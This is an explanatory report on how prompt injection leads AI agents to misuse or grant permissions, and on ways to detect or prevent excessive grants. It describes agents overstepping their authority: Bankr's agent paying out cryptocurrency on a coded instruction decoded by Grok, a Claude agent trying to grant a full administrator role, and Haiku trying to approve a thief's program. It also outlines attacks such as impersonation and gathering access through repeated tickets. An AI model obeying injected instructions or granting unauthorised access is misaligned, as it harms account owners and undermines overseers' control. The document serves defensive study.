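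AppOmni also found a separate flaw in ServiceNow's agents that let an attacker impersonate a legitimate user, CyberScoop reports. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, and it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to the same report. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) says that an attacker impersonating an administrator could have had agents create hidden accounts for later use. The agents would have followed instructions that appeared to come from their legitimate user, because an identity check was missing. A patch could add that check, but nobody can patch the discovery feature in the same way, since companies use it for legitimate work.

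### The Grok and Bankr wallet

In May 2026, an attacker used a public reply from Grok, a chatbot that answers people on the social network X, to make another AI system send away cryptocurrency. That system was the agent run by Bankr, a service that makes payments when users request them in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. Bankr said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered this one. Grok could therefore spend money by posting a public reply, apparently without anyone at xAI having decided to allow this.

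A Bankr membership token, a digital item that works like a membership card, first gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds. The attacker then posted a coded payment instruction on X. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB.

Sources disagree about where the membership token came from. BeInCrypto says the attacker gave it to the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker identified it in the wallet beforehand, which suggests it was already there. Blockchain records should settle this, since they show when a token arrived and who sent it.

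How to detect the problem depends on whether the attacker supplied the token or it was already in the wallet. If the attacker supplied it, an outsider expanded an agent's permissions just by sending it a token, and didn't need to deceive Grok for that step. A detector could have looked for a sudden increase in the wallet's powers shortly before a large payment. If the token was already there, the attacker found an existing over-broad standing permission, which a periodic review could have caught. CryptoSlate suggests reviewing any new wallet capability separately, which would work well in the first case but do little about a permission that predates the review.

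The reports also give different figures for the loss. BeInCrypto's headline gives $150,000, but its article values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an incident record with AI-generated text, gives $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and about $155,000 to $180,000 in the next. All three give the same number of tokens, so the figures probably differ because of the token price used. The final loss was smaller because, according to Bankr's founder, 80% of the funds were returned. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return that share only after the community had obtained his personal details.

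The transfer used a permission but didn't grant the attacker a lasting one. The case belongs here because the wallet's permissions had been enlarged, and because Grok, which couldn't sign a payment, could write a sentence that Bankr's more powerful agent would act on. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) argues that an agent should separately judge another agent's identity, the evidence for its claims, and its permission to ask. The reply came from Grok's account, so an identity check would have passed, but nobody had established that the account's owner wanted to pay anyone.

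According to Bankr's founder, an earlier version of its agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one model couldn't pass instructions to another. Bankr left this rule out when it rewrote the agent. It has since added a stronger block and pointed owners to a setting that stops posts on X from triggering payments. CryptoSlate notes that limits on recipients and amounts could also have prevented the transfer.

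### How often such attacks succeed

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Zhang, Fu and colleagues tried to measure the rate in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026). Their test system, GrantBox, published that March, connects agents to ten real tool servers, which are programs that let an agent use services such as email, databases and cloud computing. Together the servers offer 122 tools that require sensitive permissions.

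A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests and 50 attacks for these tools. The legitimate requests involved an average of 5.67 tools each. The attacks were shorter, and the language model rewrote each one to include a plausible reason for the harmful action. Zhang and colleagues then paired every legitimate request with five randomly chosen attacks, which gave 500 cases for each model tested in each of two modes. In one mode, the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous tool's result, and in the other it wrote a complete plan first. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

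| Model | Choosing step by step | Planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models, probably because the agent then has a plan to follow before it reads any outside material. DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with a plan. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to support this claim, and Qwen3-Max did worse than GPT-5 in both modes.

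The rates are very high, but GrantBox tested models without added defences, such as a filter on incoming text or a second model reviewing each action. The 500 cases also reuse 50 attacks about ten times each, so they are less varied than 500 separate attacks would be. The paper doesn't specify what an agent had to do for an attack to count as successful.

GrantBox offers only indirect evidence about attacks that get an agent to grant permissions. Of its attacks, 36% aimed to steal data, 24% to disrupt infrastructure and 16% to tamper with a workspace. The rest aimed to destroy data or exhaust resources. An attack on infrastructure might involve changing someone's permissions, but none of these categories requires it, and GrantBox doesn't report how many attacks involved this.

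It isn't clear whether a model would be warier of granting permissions. Zhang and colleagues believe that tampering succeeded so often because it looks less harmful, for instance when the agent only mislabels an unfinished task. Adding a reader to a folder looks about as mild. But their figures fit this explanation poorly. Tampering had the highest success rate in five of the eight combinations of model and mode, but destroying data, which hardly looks mild, had the highest rate in the other three.

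### A test with almost no successes

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a test commissioned by Anthropic and got nearly the opposite result. The test ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex coding agent with a similar reviewing model.

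The two sets of results are not comparable, because almost everything about the tests was different.

| | GrantBox | Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-v3 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5; GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Added protection | none | tested with and without a reviewing model |
| Attacks | 50, written by a language model for the available tools | 72, optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 |
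| Success | misuse of permissions in five categories, including minor tampering | irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud |
| Setting | cloud, database, email and file tools | coding agents with a browser |

The two tests used different models, and those in the Trajectory Labs test were newer and better. That test also used different attacks and a stricter definition of success, so the difference between 90.55% and zero can't be attributed to auto mode alone.

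Comparisons within the Trajectory Labs test are safer. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's reviewer appears to have prevented roughly two-thirds of those successes. For the Claude models, the average success rate without a reviewer was 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks, but very weak evidence about how much auto mode contributes.

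The true success rate could also be above zero even though no attempt succeeded. If n independent attempts all fail, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But ten runs of one scenario are not fully independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4%, and the true limit for attacks of this kind lies between 0.4% and 4%.

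Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older Claude model. An attacker with a particular target can keep revising an attack until it succeeds. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August 2026 the researcher Rehberger got attacks past Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, had responded to Anthropic's result by saying he "would love to believe" that the company had solved the problem. Rehberger's attacks show that it hasn't, though he cautions that such small samples don't give a general success rate.

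The Trajectory Labs test also has a gap in its coverage of permission grants. It counted irreversible harm as a failure, and Anthropic's examples of such harm are data theft, financial fraud and attempts to obtain passwords. A company can revoke a grant, so if an agent quietly gave an outsider access to a folder, the test might not have counted a failure until the outsider used that access.

Low rates offer less protection against grants than against most other harms because the attacker can try repeatedly and only has to succeed once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

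1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Trajectory Labs measured a 5.83% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures might alert someone. But an outsider who files twenty tickets over several months may not attract much attention, and any permission granted in response to an earlier ticket would still be in force when the last one arrived.

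## Checking a grant before it takes effect

A company that stops a bad grant before it takes effect has nothing to revoke and no stolen data to trace. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide for customers who build agents, recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before the call runs, with the identities of the agent and its user attached. A check at that moment can use the grant and the request that led to it, but not the recipient's later behaviour.

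### Warning signs in the grant itself

Some grants look suspicious even if you know nothing about the task. A simple program can check for the five features in the table. The wildcard in the first row is a symbol that stands for any name, so a single rule can cover every file or every action.

| Feature | Harmful grants it catches | Legitimate grants it also flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard or administrator role | control of a whole account when the task needed one file | a backup agent that has to read every file |
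| Unlimited amount | an approval that lets a thief empty a wallet | an approval for a trading service the owner uses daily |
| No expiry date | access that an outsider can still use next year | most ordinary staff access |
| Unknown or external recipient | an outsider in the payroll group | auditors, contractors and new staff not yet in the directory |
| Right to grant permissions onward | a recipient who can let others in | the access assistant itself, and managers who run their own groups |

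A feature of a grant is useful as a warning sign only if it is rare among legitimate grants. Approvals under Ethereum's common token standard never have an expiry date, so a missing date doesn't help identify over-broad grants there. A missing date would be a stronger warning sign in a company whose access system sets an end date by default, because someone must have removed the default.

A program also needs a list of known recipients to recognise an unknown one. Anthropic's auto mode uses such information to check whether the destination is public, private or trusted when Claude is about to upload code, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another.

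Two permissions can show the same warning sign but differ greatly in how much they allow. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish what each permission allows. In Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach Microsoft's office and directory services, either of two permissions lets a program create permission grants. One covers 11 operations and the other 355. Microsoft rates both at level 4 on its four-level privilege scale, so a detector that relied on the scale would treat them as equally serious, and a reviewer who saw only the rating would have no reason to suggest the narrower one.

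A company could reduce false alarms by flagging only grants with at least two of the features. Administrator roles and outside recipients are each fairly common in honest work, but an administrator role for an outsider is rare. However, the stricter rule could miss an administrator role for an employee whose account an attacker controls. If the role had an expiry date and the detector missed that administrators can grant permissions, it would find only one feature and let the grant through.

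None of these rules stops an attacker who asks for limited access. If a false ticket leads the access assistant to give the wrong employee ninety days of read-only access to the payroll folder, the grant has none of the five features. It is wrong only because nobody with the authority to decide asked for it, and you can't tell that from the grant alone.

### Comparing the grant with the request

Comparing a grant with the request can reveal excess permissions, as in Anthropic's billing case, where Claude tried to grant a full administrator role instead of read-only access. The table scores that role and a correct one by how far each exceeds the request. Each part of a grant's scope receives its full weight if it goes beyond the request and zero otherwise. The weights are illustrative.

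| Part of the scope | What the request supports | Weight | Read-only billing role | Full administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | reading | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Resource | billing information | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Authority to grant | none | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recipient | the intended person | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Period | no permanent access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 1 | 11 |

Anthropic's short account doesn't include who would receive the roles or for how long, so in the table both roles are assumed to go to the right person and have no expiry date.

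The administrator role would score higher under any positive weights, because it exceeds the request in every way the billing role does, and in three more. Weights matter more when two grants are excessive in different ways, for instance if one allows reading the whole account for a day and the other allows editing billing details indefinitely. They also affect which grants reach the company's alert threshold.

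If the person had asked Claude to create a new administrator, the same role would match the request in its actions, resources and authority to grant, and its score would fall from 11 to 1. A detector that looked only for administrator roles would flag it in both cases.

This comparison works only if the company can trust the request. If an attacker wrote the ticket, a grant that gives the attacker what they asked for will pass the check. The comparison should therefore use the record of the manager's approval, as in Vuppala's proposal. The company must also translate a phrase such as "read-only billing access" into specific actions and resources, a judgement that a language model made in Anthropic's case. Anthropic chose that case as one of three internal successes and doesn't report how many mismatched roles auto mode let through. The case is therefore evidence that the comparison can work,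 but not of how reliable it is.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A cloud role may contain dozens of rules with wildcards and exceptions, so a person can't easily see whether one set of rules allows more than another. They can find out with a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

The company first writes a reference policy that sets out the most the agent may have. The solver then looks for a request r that satisfies

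New(r) ∧ ¬Reference(r),

which means that the new policy allows the request and the reference policy denies it. If the solver finds such a request, the company has a concrete example of what the new policy would add. If it proves that there is none, the new policy allows nothing beyond the reference. AWS offers a comparison of this kind as a custom policy check in IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for examining cloud permissions.

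In the following invented example, each policy has two rules, and a denial overrides a permission.

| Policy | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | allow reading files whose path begins with `reports/` | deny access to files whose path begins with `reports/payroll/` |
| New | allow reading files whose path begins with `reports/sales/` | allow reading files whose path begins with `reports/pay` |

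Both new rules look narrower than the reference policy's permission to read all reports. Whoever wrote the `reports/pay` rule may have been thinking of a folder called `payments`.

The solver searches for a file that the new policy lets the agent read and the reference policy does not. The sales rule yields no such file, because any path beginning with `reports/sales/` is inside `reports/` and outside `reports/payroll/`, so the reference policy allows it too. The other rule allows the agent to read any path beginning with `reports/pay`, including `reports/payroll/march`, which the reference policy denies. The solver returns this path as a counterexample.

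If the author changes the rule to `reports/payments/`, no counterexample remains. The proof then covers every possible file name, including those of files that don't exist yet, which testing a sample of names couldn't do. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, uses a solver to check cryptocurrency transactions and values counterexamples because an agent or a person can act on them. A reviewer will probably understand the mistake faster from seeing the payroll file than from a general warning about wildcards.

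In the billing case, a reference policy that allowed only reading billing information would have been enough. The solver could have returned almost any administrative action as a counterexample.

A grant can pass the proof and still be too broad, because the reference policy may itself be too broad. If R is the set of permissions that the reference allows, the solver can prove that G − R is empty, meaning the grant G stays within the reference. The excess is G − N, where N is the set of permissions the task needs, and R may be much larger than N. If a company's reference policy lets its agent read all reports, a role that reads all reports will pass even when the task needs only one. Ghosh makes the same point about his own system, where correctly proving that a grant meets a weak policy gives only a weak guarantee.

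If a company used the agent's current policy as the reference because it already exists, the solver would detect added permissions but not existing excess. An agent that began with permissions across the whole AWS account, like those that AgentCore's toolkit sets up, would pass every check unless someone tried to give it more.

The power to grant permissions also needs special care, because the solver finds no difference if both policies let the agent edit its own role. The reference policy should therefore explicitly deny role changes. Even then, the proof covers only the two policies compared, and the agent may have more permissions through other roles or other agents.

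### Computing the smallest set of permissions

A close-fitting reference policy requires an estimate of N. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes one from the tool calls listed in the agent's plan. It finds the permissions that would allow all these calls with as little excess as possible, and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have.

This is harder than it sounds because several permissions may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 calls. Suppose a plan contains calls A and B, and the service offers three permissions:

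- Permission 1 allows A and three other calls.
- Permission 2 allows B and four other calls.
- Permission 3 allows A, B and four other calls.

If the agent picks the narrowest permission for each call separately, it gets permissions 1 and 2. Together they allow nine calls if they don't overlap, while permission 3 alone allows six.

MiniScope finds the best combination with an integer program, a calculation in which each choice must be a whole number. It sets x_v to 1 if it requests permission v and to 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

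Σ cost(v) · x_v,

subject to the condition that, for each planned call, at least one of the requested permissions allows it. The cost of a permission is the number of calls it allows, although developers can substitute another measure.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the permissions from the same plan and documentation. They used ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, but a language model wrote the user requests. They treated MiniScope's answer as the best set of permissions, so the comparison couldn't reveal any mistakes in it. Models from GPT-5's class chose that set 70% to 83% of the time, and two models that anyone can download did so 20% to 34% of the time. The better models usually chose enough permissions for the task, so most of their errors were choosing too many.

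The integer program increased the running time by 1% to 6%. The language model needed about 50,000 extra tokens ($0.063) for each request that involved several applications.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. They compared the permissions each connector requested with the smallest set that would support its advertised tools, and found that six connectors requested more than that.

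| Connector | Calls allowed by the permissions requested | Calls allowed by the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

Differences in the number of permissions don't show how serious the excess was. ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were only for reading emails and events, but they requested permission to change and delete them. The extra file permission in Claude's connector, by contrast, was optional.

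MiniScope's main weakness is that it works out permissions from the agent's plan, which an attacker may have influenced. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the new plan needs full access to the mailbox. The user then has to notice that replying shouldn't require full access and refuse. If the user had already chosen "Always allow" for full access, MiniScope wouldn't ask.

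### When there is no smallest grant

MiniScope always returns an answer, but sometimes no single grant is the smallest. For example, Xu describes two Google permissions that each let an agent read information about a BigQuery database project. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Neither includes all of the other's operations. A rule that counts operations, like MiniScope's, would pick the first, while a company worried about damage to its database might prefer the read-only one.

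Xu found that 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph had no unique smallest grant, depending on the type of access, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. He generated the tasks from the structure of the published tables, so the rates may differ for the work people give agents.

He then compared the competing grants by four measures of risk: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and how much administrative power they give. For 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of the Microsoft pairs, which grant was riskier depended on the measure.

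Xu let six leading models choose from a list of grants that included some unnecessarily large ones. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal grant, one that contained no smaller sufficient grant. In 22.1% of decisions, however, another option was at least as good on all four measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

A detector shouldn't flag a grant merely because it differs from a solver's answer, since both may be equally defensible. The case for flagging it is much stronger if another grant is sufficient for the task and allows only part of what the proposed one allows. The proposed grant is then too broad by any of these measures.

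### Limiting each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an agent needs at each step. Before deployment, the system lists the agent's tools and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, a tool is high-risk if it makes a lasting change outside the agent, so a tool that adds people to groups would be high-risk and one that searches the staff directory would not.

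At each step, the agent proposes the tools it wants to use, and a fixed rule decides which remain available:

- If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, all low-risk tools remain available.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, only those tools remain available.
- If it proposes a mixture, only the low-risk tools remain available, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A language model then judges every high-risk call. It sees a summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

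The judge is essential because the filter relies on the agent's own proposals. If a false ticket leads the access assistant to propose only adding an outsider to a group as its next step, the filter leaves the tool for that step available, and the judge has to refuse the call. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge in a test, more attacks succeeded.

The full AgenTRIM system was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with 97 legitimate tasks and 629 versions containing an attack. AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than any of the benchmark's four built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. However, the agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

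Checks need to cover how an agent uses its tools, not only which tools it has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks confuse making a tool available with authorising its use. The access assistant may legitimately need its group tool for a ticket, but that need doesn't determine whom it may add or to which group.

*SkillScope* restricts individual actions. In tests of agent skills, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete their legitimate tasks. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests tokens that each name a permitted action and resource, and the service checks the token before acting. The paper uses limits written by hand for every task, so its method can enforce limits that someone has already specified, but it does not show how to derive them from a user's request.

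### Deriving limits from the user's words

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the limits from the task itself. When a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can normally ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so it doesn't learn what amount or recipient the user intended. A $500 limit would reduce the damage, but it would still let the agent send $499 instead of $100.

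Narrower permissions can't cover every case, because some amounts aren't known in advance. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. The proposed system, PAuth, handles this in four steps:

1. Chase receives the user's original task and uses a language model to work out the transfer it should expect, which is a payment to the user's Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four.
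2. Citi gives the agent the balance in a signed record that also shows where the figure came from, so the agent can't alter it unnoticed.
3. The agent requests the transfer and passes on the signed record.
4. Chase compares the request with the transfer it expected. If the Citi balance is $400, a payment of $100 to that account goes through. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

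In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls. The harmful calls changed an amount or recipient, substituted another tool, or skipped a condition the user had set. If the cases were independent, the upper limits under the 3/n rule would be 3% for the false positive rate and about 0.5% for the miss rate. Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves from a limited set of services, so errors could be more common in ordinary use.

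The results also depend on strong assumptions: that the user reviews every task carefully before submitting it, that each service reports its own data truthfully, and that the service's language model translates the task correctly. Because PAuth stops any unexpected call, Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary questions to the user. They treat ambiguous requests as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

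For the access assistant, "add this analyst to the readers of the sales reports" specifies the recipient, group and level of access. No check can derive an exact limit from "give the new analyst what she needs", because it doesn't specify the group or level of access. PAuth's own authorisation ends with the task, but if the task is to add someone to a group, the permission this creates continues afterwards. Comparing the grant with the request can't show when that permission should end unless the request includes an end date.

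### Unlimited approvals in cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency wallets show how easily rules about a grant's appearance can fail. In *Wallet Probe*, Hu, He and Wang (2025) tested 39 browser extensions: 34 wallets and five tools that check transactions for other wallets. Their program sent requests to each extension and checked the screen for a warning.

Twenty of the 39 extensions warned the user about a function that approves everything at once, but not about an ordinary approval for the largest possible amount. In the common standards, these functions serve different kinds of token, but either can give someone control over all the owner's holdings of a particular token. In total, 29 extensions failed to warn about some form of approval. Fourteen stopped warning when the researchers changed the format of a request without changing its effect.

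A detector for coding agents might make the same mistake by flagging a rule that allows every shell command but missing the equivalent rule for Python.

Hu and colleagues also counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, which they interpret as a sign of widespread potential exploitation. The count includes approvals that applications request for convenience, so it does not measure attacks. If attackers had been behind 10,000 of these approvals and every approval had triggered a warning, fewer than 1% of the warnings would have been correct.

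The recipient's history appears to be more informative. In March 2025, up to 9,136 newly published programs included the approve-everything function. Of these, 64.5% came from addresses that others had already flagged for phishing. A wallet that checked this history as well as whether the amount was unlimited could give far fewer warnings about legitimate approvals, but it would miss attackers who used a new address.

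A list of dangerous functions would always be incomplete, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking whether a transaction would result in an approval, whichever function it uses, and whether the amount is abnormal.

### Checking the effects of a transaction

Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing checks grants before they take effect for agents that control wallets. It runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet would change, including its balances, the approvals that would remain in place, and the ownership of any programs it controls. The agent can't sign anything itself. A separate guard signs the transaction only if these changes comply with the owner's policy.

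The policy's permission rules require that no untrusted program keeps an approval after the transaction and that the wallet keeps ownership of its programs. An unlimited approval for a trusted service can pass. The guard therefore flags fewer legitimate approvals than a rule against all unlimited amounts would, but the owner has to maintain a list of trusted services.

An accurate preview can become outdated before the transaction takes effect, for example if an attacker replaces the code of a program that the transaction uses. The guard therefore attaches limits that the wallet checks during the real transaction. A solver first proves that any result within those limits would satisfy the policy's rules on value. If the real result is outside the limits, the wallet cancels the entire transaction.

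Ghosh compared the system with two simpler checks in 140 harmful and 120 legitimate scenarios. One was an allowlist, a fixed list of approved programs, functions and recipients. The other previewed a transaction's effects but attached no limits to the real transaction.

| Check | Harmful scenarios missed | Legitimate scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 40 of 140 (28.6%) | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
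| Preview only | 59 of 140 (42.1%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 9 of 140 (6.4%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |

These figures give a misleading impression of how well the checks detect harmful grants. Only 30 of the harmful scenarios involved an unlimited approval or a transfer of ownership to an attacker, and all three checks stopped all 30. The allowlist's 40 misses were all trades or payments in which conditions changed after the check. For grants, Proof-Gated Signing improved on the allowlist only by refusing fewer legitimate transactions. Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, and he warns against treating the results as an estimate of how the system would perform against real attacks.

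His test with live agents was much smaller. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each carried out ten wallet tasks, six of which contained a prompt injection. The agents ignored or declined most of the injections, but both proposed a deposit into a fake service, which the guard refused. Haiku reported that it had also tried to follow instructions to approve a thief's program and to transfer ownership, but a separate safety filter blocked those attempts before they reached the guard. The test therefore provides no evidence about how the guard handles harmful grants. Ghosh had also told the agents they were working on a test system, which may have made them more cautious.

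On some systems, an owner can grant an approval by signing a message without sending a transaction, and the guard does not check these messages. Its guarantee also excludes digital collectibles, the assets usually covered by the approve-everything function that Hu and colleagues studied.

In an ordinary company, the access a permission gives can also change after it is checked. Suppose a reviewer approves an analyst's access to a folder of sales reports, and a colleague later moves the payroll file into it. The analyst can now read the payroll file without a new grant. A wallet can enforce limits when a transaction runs, but a check on a standing permission would have to run again whenever the folder's contents or the membership of a group with access to it changed.

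Small grants can also add up. The nine attacks that Proof-Gated Signing missed each consisted of 20 to 30 trades, with a loss on each trade small enough to satisfy the policy. Only a $5,000 budget for the whole session limited the damage. An outsider could similarly collect narrow permissions through a series of reasonable-looking tickets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limiting such accumulation among the field's main unsolved problems. To notice accumulation, a reviewer needs to see the recipient's existing permissions as well as the new one.

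## Finding excess in permissions already granted

An auditor has to examine the permissions agents already hold, because a check on new grants misses those granted before the check existed and those an agent no longer needs but has kept.

### Listing the agents

The audit starts with a list of agents. In its guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a stated purpose. An entry for the assistant that handles access requests might look like this.

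| Field | Entry | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | its own account, shared with no other agent | telling its actions apart from everyone else's |
| Owner | the head of IT support | asking whether it still needs a permission |
| Purpose | adding staff to read-only groups after a manager approves | estimating what it needs |
| Permissions | the groups it can change and the files it can open | finding the excess |
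| Who can instruct it | anyone who can file a ticket | tracing who could misuse it |

The last row is easy to leave out, because people who file tickets may have no permissions over the payroll group themselves.

Giving each agent a separate identity matters most when something goes wrong. Agents that serve a whole company often run under a shared service account (an account for programs), according to an article that the vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News. Suppose three agents share an account called "automation", and the log records that "automation" added someone to the payroll group. The entry doesn't show which agent made the change or which employee asked for it. To stop the agent responsible, the security team has to cut off all three.

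Wing gives the example of a new hire who asked a marketing agent to analyse why customers were leaving. The agent gave him details about specific customers that he couldn't have opened himself, and a log of that access would name only the agent. Wing doesn't name the new hire's company or say how common the problem is, and it sells a product that looks for such gaps between a user's access and an agent's.

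Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and the user it was acting for. An identifier should also link the original request to each tool call and the resulting change, so that an investigator can trace a payroll grant back to a ticket. The requester's name should come from the system that received the request, since a deceived agent might record the wrong person. Microsoft warns against logging only the model's responses, because a response such as "I've fixed the access problem" doesn't show what the agent changed. This advice is sensible, but Microsoft presents no data on how many bad grants it would help a company find.

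### Looking for unused permissions

The simplest way to look for excess is to compare the permissions an agent holds (G) with those it used during an observation window (U), and propose removing the difference, G − U.

AWS and Google Cloud both offer tools for finding excess permissions. According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, customers can choose how long a permission must go unused before the tool reports it, from 1 to 365 days. The default was 90 days when AWS introduced the feature. Security Hub, which collects security warnings for AWS customers, runs a version with a fixed 90-day window, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. It repeats the analysis every 24 hours and can draft a replacement policy that keeps only the permissions the agent has used.

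Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that bases its recommendations on at most 90 days of data. By default, it waits for all 90 days of data before recommending anything. Customers can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for a project, but the recommendations may be less accurate. A person has to review each recommendation and decide whether to apply it.

The providers' records of use have gaps, which can make a permission look used or unused when it isn't:

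- AWS does not include operations on stored data, such as reading a file, in its information on when an agent last used each action.
- That information also omits PassRole, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service. An agent can use it to gain further permissions, so an auditor would particularly want to know about it.
- AWS counts refused requests when it reports which services an agent last accessed. An agent can therefore appear to use a service that has turned down every request.
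- Google Cloud counts a permission as used if a program merely tests whether it has it. An agent that tested all its permissions whenever it started would appear to need every one.

Security Hub closes an unused-permission finding when someone uses the permission. That is reasonable if an agent has run a yearly report, but an attacker who took over the agent and used a forgotten administrator permission would also close the finding. The first use of a long-unused permission should therefore trigger its own alert.

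### How often a needed permission looks unused

A needed permission can go unused for months, like the access assistant's permission to remove people from groups when they leave the company. Suppose an agent uses a permission at random r times a year, with each use independent of the others. In a window of d days, the expected number of uses is rd/365, and the chance of seeing none is

exp(−rd/365).

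If two people leave each year, the chance that nobody leaves during a 90-day window is exp(−0.493), or about 61%. The auditor would then be more likely than not to propose removing a permission that the job needs. A 365-day window reduces the chance to about 14%.

| Uses per year | 30-day window | 90-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| 2 | 85% | 61% | 14% |
| 4 | 72% | 37% | 2% |
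| 12 | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |

These errors add up across permissions. If an agent needs ten permissions and uses each one twice a year on average, at independent random times, the chance that at least one looks unused over 365 days is about 77%. Even for a single permission, reducing the chance to 5% would take a window of about 547 days, and AWS's tool allows no more than 365.

A longer window also delays the audit. Access Analyzer examines only permissions that are at least as old as the window, so a company that chose 365 days would never get a result for an agent that existed for only six months.

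Many rare tasks follow a schedule, which breaks the assumption of random use. Suppose an agent runs a job on 10 January every year. The formula gives a 37% chance that a 365-day window will miss it, but the true chance is zero, because any such window includes a 10 January. With a 90-day window, a review on a random date will miss the job about 75% of the time, close to the formula's 78%. But a company that reviews permissions every quarter, rather than on random dates, would see the job in one review and miss it in the other three, so it would certainly propose removing the permission within a year.

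Even a 365-day window can miss an annual job that runs later than it did the year before. If the job ran on 10 January last year and is due on 20 January this year, a review on 15 January will find no use of the permission. The agent's owner may know about the job, so it is worth asking them before removing anything.

Uses can also cluster. If both of a year's departures happen in the same week, they are no easier to catch than one, and the chance of missing them in a 90-day window is closer to 78% than 61%.

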